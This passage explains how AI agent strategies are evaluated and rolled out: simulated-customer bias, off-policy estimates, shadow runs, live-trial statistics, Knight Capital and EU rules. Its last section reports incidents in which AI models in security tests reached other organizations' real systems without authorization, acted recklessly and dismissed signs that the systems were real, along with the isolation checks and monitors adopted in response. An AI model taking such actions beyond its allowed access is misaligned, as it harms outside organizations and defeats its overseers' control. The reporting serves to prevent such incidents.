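The human results have limits too, because the participants were paid to play a part and had nothing at stake. Someone who has actually lost a ticket may be less patient, so the figure in live use could be even lower than 63.6%.

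### Different customers, different errors

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. The researchers first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so an agent could appear to improve by about nine percentage points just because the simulated customer changed.

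The human tests used 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how many of five simulated runs the agent had completed successfully. On tasks where every simulated run had failed, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On those with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Selection luck explains part of the first result, since a task with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time, but it can't easily explain the second.

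The rate averaged over all six levels was 50% in simulation and 45.2% with the Americans. But at individual levels, the simulated rate was off by an average of 15.1 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A team could apply SureSim's correction by giving the same tasks to people and to simulated customers. Because the errors run in both directions, the correction would be imprecise without many human conversations.

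The errors also differed between groups. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The average error at each level was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% for SAE speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between the countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

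A single correction would hide these differences. Subtracting 4.8 points from the simulated 50% gives the right average for the American participants, 45.2%, but that figure is still almost 12 points too high for the older speakers of African American Vernacular English. A team that expects to serve several groups needs paired trials with each of them.

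## Releasing a strategy in stages

A failure in live use can lose a customer's savings or injure someone, while a failure in a paired trial usually means a dropped mug or a wasted conversation. Careful teams therefore release a strategy in stages. They first estimate its score from records of past decisions. Next they run it without carrying out its decisions, then use it for a small share of the real work, and finally for the rest, with the old strategy ready to take over again.

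### Estimating from logged decisions

A company that already runs a strategy usually has a log of the situations it met, the actions it took and the results. Off-policy evaluation uses this log to estimate how well a different strategy would have done. This puts nothing real at risk, because the new strategy doesn't act.

Suppose a shop offers a discount to a random 20% of hesitant customers and is considering raising that to 60%. In the log, the average profit per customer is $8 with the discount and $5 without it. Importance sampling weights each logged customer by the new strategy's chance of taking the logged action divided by the old strategy's chance. Customers who got the discount have a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the others have a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The estimated profit under the new strategy is 0.2 × 3 × $8 + 0.8 × 0.5 × $5 = $6.80 per customer, compared with $5.60 now.

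When a strategy makes several decisions in a row, the weights multiply. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate a weighted return for each logged run of T decisions:

weighted return = R × π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/β(a_T|s_T)

R is the run's total reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1. π(a|s) is the new strategy's chance of taking action a in situation s, and β(a|s) is the old strategy's. The average weighted return is correct on average as long as the old strategy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If the shop has never offered a 40% discount, its log contains no information about what one would do. The log of a strategy that always takes the same action in the same situation is therefore of little use for judging a different strategy.

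Logs of people's choices can also be biased. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, point out that the factors that lead a user to choose a particular language model can also affect how the user judges its answers. For example, if programmers save the strongest model for their hardest problems, it may get lower ratings than a weaker one. Assigning models at random removes this bias, but such experiments are scarce and costly, so Jin and Syrgkanis combine a small randomized experiment with a large log.

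### When the new strategy differs from the old

Because the weights are multiplied, the estimate becomes much less precise as the two strategies diverge. Suppose the old strategy chose between two actions with equal chance, 20 times per run, and the company has logged 100,000 runs. The last column of the table gives the effective number of runs, the number of logged runs divided by the average squared weight. The log gives about as precise an estimate as that many direct trials of the new strategy would.

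| New strategy's chance of its preferred action | Largest possible weight | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38 | 45,600 |
| 70% | 837 | 5,100 |
| 80% | 12,100 | 210 |
| 90% | 127,000 | 5 |

In the last row, nearly all the logged runs have tiny weights, and the estimate depends on whether the log happens to contain a few runs that closely resemble the new strategy.

A team deciding on release needs a figure that the real score is unlikely to fall below. The standard Hoeffding bound gives one with confidence 1 − δ:

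lower bound = average − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of runs and b is the largest possible weighted return. Thomas and colleagues tried it on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. In 100,000 runs of 20 steps, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but in theory a weighted return could have exceeded a billion. The 95% lower bound was −5,831,000, which is useless because the score can't be negative.

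Their remedy is to replace every weighted return above a cap c with c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound for the capped returns is also valid for the original ones. If V is the variance of the capped returns, the bound becomes

lower bound = capped average − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

A lower cap makes the last term smaller but discards more real reward. The method uses a twentieth of the runs to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound, so the cap isn't fitted to chance variation in the data used for the bound. In the example, the best cap was about 100. With that cap, the last term was only about 0.009 and the lower bound rose to 0.154.

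In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh use this kind of bound to decide whether a strategy passes validation. The user chooses a minimum score, such as the current strategy's, and the algorithm has at most a δ chance of returning a strategy that scores below it.

Capping doesn't restore information that the log lacks. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) notes that a tight bound can take ten million runs, and in its comparison the capped bound stayed close to zero at every sample size. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concludes that the need for data rules the method out in fields such as robotics. Another option is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, which gives an estimate that can vary much less but is biased, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

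Even a precise estimate describes conditions under the old strategy. If the shop starts giving discounts to 60% of hesitant customers, more customers may learn to hesitate so that they get one.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new strategy receives live inputs and makes decisions, but only the old strategy's decisions take effect. This can reveal faults that might not show up in a clean log, such as late data, missing fields or a model that takes four seconds to make a decision due in one. It also shows how often the two strategies disagree. If they differ on 2% of 10,000 decisions, a person can read all 200 cases before any of the new strategy's decisions take effect.

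The risk is small as long as the shadow decisions have no effect. A shadow trading program, for example, needs live prices but shouldn't have a password that lets it send orders.

Shadow running cannot show how customers or markets would react to the new agent. If a shadow support agent would have refused a refund, nobody learns how the customer would have replied, because the customer is answering the old agent. After the two agents first disagree, the new agent is therefore continuing a conversation it would not have had. Similarly, a shadow purchase at the current price assumes that someone would have sold at that price. The futures agents described earlier, which traded with play money, were in effect shadow running, so even a profit would not have shown whether real orders would have moved the price.

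### A small live trial

In a live trial, the strategy acts, and the team can finally observe the reaction to its actions. Limits on the trial keep the possible damage small. For example, a support agent might handle 1% of customers, chosen at random, and refund at most $50 to each and $1,000 a day in total. The limits also restrict what the team can learn. A trial with a $50 cap provides no evidence about how the agent would handle a $5,000 claim.

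How many trials are enough depends on the failure rate the team can accept. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

By the rule of three, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure (exactly 2,995) to show with 95% confidence that a strategy fails less than once in 1,000 trials. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,750 trials, and one that allows two needs about 6,300.

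A warehouse robot that performs a task a thousand times a day could finish 3,000 trials in three days, but Badithela and colleagues note that robotics studies typically report 20 to 40 real trials. Even if every trial succeeds, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% after 20 trials and 7% after 40.

The test also rejects many strategies that are good enough. A strategy that fails once in 2,000 trials is twice as reliable as the standard requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At one failure in 10,000, the chance is 74%. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use, so 3,000 lifts of the same box provide much weaker evidence. If the team changes the strategy after a failure, the earlier trials no longer count in full, because the new version may fail in new ways.

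### Looking at results before the end

People should watch a live trial while it runs, since they may have to stop it. But if they also declare success as soon as the results look good, the usual error rates no longer apply. Suppose two strategies are equally good, and a team compares them with a test that has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. That figure holds if the team tests once, at the end. The chance rises to about 14% with five equally spaced tests, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. With enough tests, the team will almost certainly find a false difference.

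The rule of three fails in the same way if a team restarts the count after each failure. A strategy with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt and a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

*Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's claim that repeating its procedure k times has at most a 2δ chance of letting through a bad strategy. The correct limit is kδ, where δ is the limit for one round. For ten rounds at δ = 5%, that is 50%, though the true chance may be lower.

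A sequential test stays valid however often the team checks the results. PACE uses one such test, a betting game, to judge edits to an agent's instructions, and a team can adapt it to failure rates. As in PACE, the stake starts at 1, and the team approves the strategy if the stake reaches 20. In the adapted version, each success multiplies the stake by 1.0009 and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

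Without a failure, this takes about 3,330 trials, only 11% more than the fixed plan. A failure sets the count back by about 2,560 trials, but the team doesn't have to start again or plan for the failure in advance. Sequential tests can also stop early when a result is clear, which is why Badithela and colleagues point to them as a way to compare robots with fewer trials.

The standard for stopping a trial because of harm can be less strict. A false alarm only delays the trial, so a team can reasonably pause after a single serious failure.

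### Simulator errors that live trials can correct

Live results can also improve the simulator, but they correct only some of its errors. *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a program that sends vans to test people for HIV. The program's simulator uses two years of clinic data to predict how many new cases a van will find in each zone.

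One source of error is how earlier staff made their decisions. Suppose a zone has an outbreak one week in five. A van finds 10 new cases in an outbreak week and 2 in any other week. If staff sent vans only during outbreaks, the data show 10 cases per visit, but a van sent in a random week would find 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 on average. Sending vans in randomly chosen weeks would correct the estimate, whereas more data from the same staff would still show 10 cases per visit.

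The simulator may also have the wrong form, for example by assuming that cases rise in proportion to the number of vans when they actually level off. Parikh and colleagues prove a version of the simulation lemma that separates the two sources of error, and show that randomized trials can correct the first but not a wrong form. That limit applies as long as the team keeps the same kind of model. If trial data show that the model fits badly, the team can build a different one.

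Even a correctable error in the simulator persists if the deployed strategy never reaches the situations where the error would show. A vending machine stocked with ten sandwiches a day sells ten whether customers want ten or fifteen, so a rise in demand doesn't appear in its sales records. Parikh and colleagues distinguish errors in situations the deployed strategy visits, which ordinary use will gradually correct, from errors in situations it never visits. In a version of the combination lock described earlier, where the simulator undervalues the reward at the end, learning only from ordinary use never corrects the error, however long the strategy runs. Someone has to deliberately try actions that look like mistakes in the simulator.

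Such tests cost money even if nothing has changed. Parikh and colleagues simulated 999 vending machines for 1,024 days while demand in some areas drifted from what the planner's simulator assumed. When overstocking was cheap, no method of gathering data did more than a few percent better than following the original simulator. When overstocking was expensive and a rise in demand affected many machines, small planned tests raised the value by a median of 72%, while refitting the model to ordinary sales raised it by 51%.

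When demand had not changed, the planned tests usually lost about 2% of the value. Two methods that kept experimenting on the whole fleet lost much more: 16% to 30% for one and 87% to 96% for the other. This is a good argument for a limited trial, but the exact figures mean little because the "real" machines were also simulated and each of the two methods ran with only one group of settings. The planner's simulator helped decide whether a test was worth running, but it was no better than chance at choosing among the candidate tests.

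### Wider release and a way back

After a successful trial, a team might move from 1% of the work to 5%, then 25%, then all of it. Larger stages reveal failures that were too rare or too slow to appear earlier. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 cases has a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 trials, but it will occur about once a day in a service with 100,000 daily customers.

Increasing a strategy's scale can also change its results. Under the square-root rule for price impact, raising order size from 5% of the planned amount to the full amount makes the extra cost per share about 4.5 times as high. Keeping a small random share of the work on the old strategy therefore helps the team interpret a decline. If both strategies get worse, conditions have probably changed, but if only the new one does, the team has a reason to go back to the old one.

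The team also needs to know what results to expect. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) studied two large supply-chain deployments in which a new strategy replaced an old one. Forecasting models trained on simulated runs of the new strategy predicted real results better than the same models trained on records of the old strategy, even though the simulator had measurable errors. Adjusting the forecasts as real results came in improved them further, especially over short periods.

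For a return to the old version to work in practice, that version must still run on today's data, and someone must have the authority to switch to it at once. Switching back doesn't recover a deleted record or money paid to a fraudster, so irreversible actions need tight limits for longer than reversible ones.

A release can fail even if the new strategy is sound, as happened at the American broker Knight Capital in 2012. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight was updating the program that sent its customers' orders to the market, and a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once turned on a now-abandoned function, and that function was still on the eighth server. When trading opened on August 1, that server kept sending orders to the market without registering that the customers' orders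 had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Testing the new code in a simulator would not have revealed this, because the faulty server wasn't running it. Checking that all eight servers had the same version would have revealed it, and so would a limit on trades per customer order, since the average was almost 19,000. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven correct servers, which caused the old function to run on those as well.

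### What the rules require

EU rules for algorithmic trading require several of these precautions. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must test its algorithms in an environment separate from the one where it trades. A person chosen by senior management must approve each deployment or substantial update. Before deployment, the firm must also set limits on:

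- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the size of its positions
- the number of trading venues it uses

The firm must be able to switch the algorithm off when stressed markets make it necessary. It must also test its systems at twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months and review any material change to its live systems before making it. The European Commission explains in the introduction to the rules that controlled deployment applies even to an algorithm that has already worked on another venue. The UK kept the regulation when it left the EU.

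A separate test environment would not have caught Knight's mistake, which existed only on the live servers, but limits on orders could have contained it. The rules are meant to keep markets orderly and don't require a strategy to be profitable, so a strategy that did well in its backtest by luck can meet every requirement and then lose money.

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 allows simulation to supply part of the evidence for approving a fully automated vehicle. The manufacturer must show what its simulation tools can do, how accurately they reproduce measured data, and whether their data and algorithms are sound. It must also show that the people using the tools have the necessary training and that the tools suit the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, so a simulator that is accurate for dry motorways wouldn't qualify as evidence about driving through snow in a city.

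### Keeping the simulation isolated

A strategy can also affect real systems before anyone intends to release it, if the simulation is connected to them by mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

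Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' behavior. Anthropic investigated further, and its September assessment found that the models had also acted recklessly and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. In a later simulated copy of one incident, the model involved took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models said they were in a simulation, which was true this time.

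Better behavior would therefore help, but a team can't rely on an agent to notice where it is. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The team has to check that isolation before exploration starts, because the search will try actions with unknown effects, and one of them may be irreversible. Reviewing the records afterwards is too late to prevent an incident and can also miss it. Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, only in August, after an earlier review of about 141,000 runs had missed it.

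Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the environment's configuration. The company now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Before the runs begin, the model under test should try to find a way out of the environment, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second isolated environment. Partners should confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for a solution elsewhere. A monitor should stop any run that leaves the permitted area.

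The instructions should also tell the agent not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is none. If the isolation fails, the instruction not to go online still applies, but an agent that believes there is no internet has reason to treat whatever it reaches as part of the exercise.
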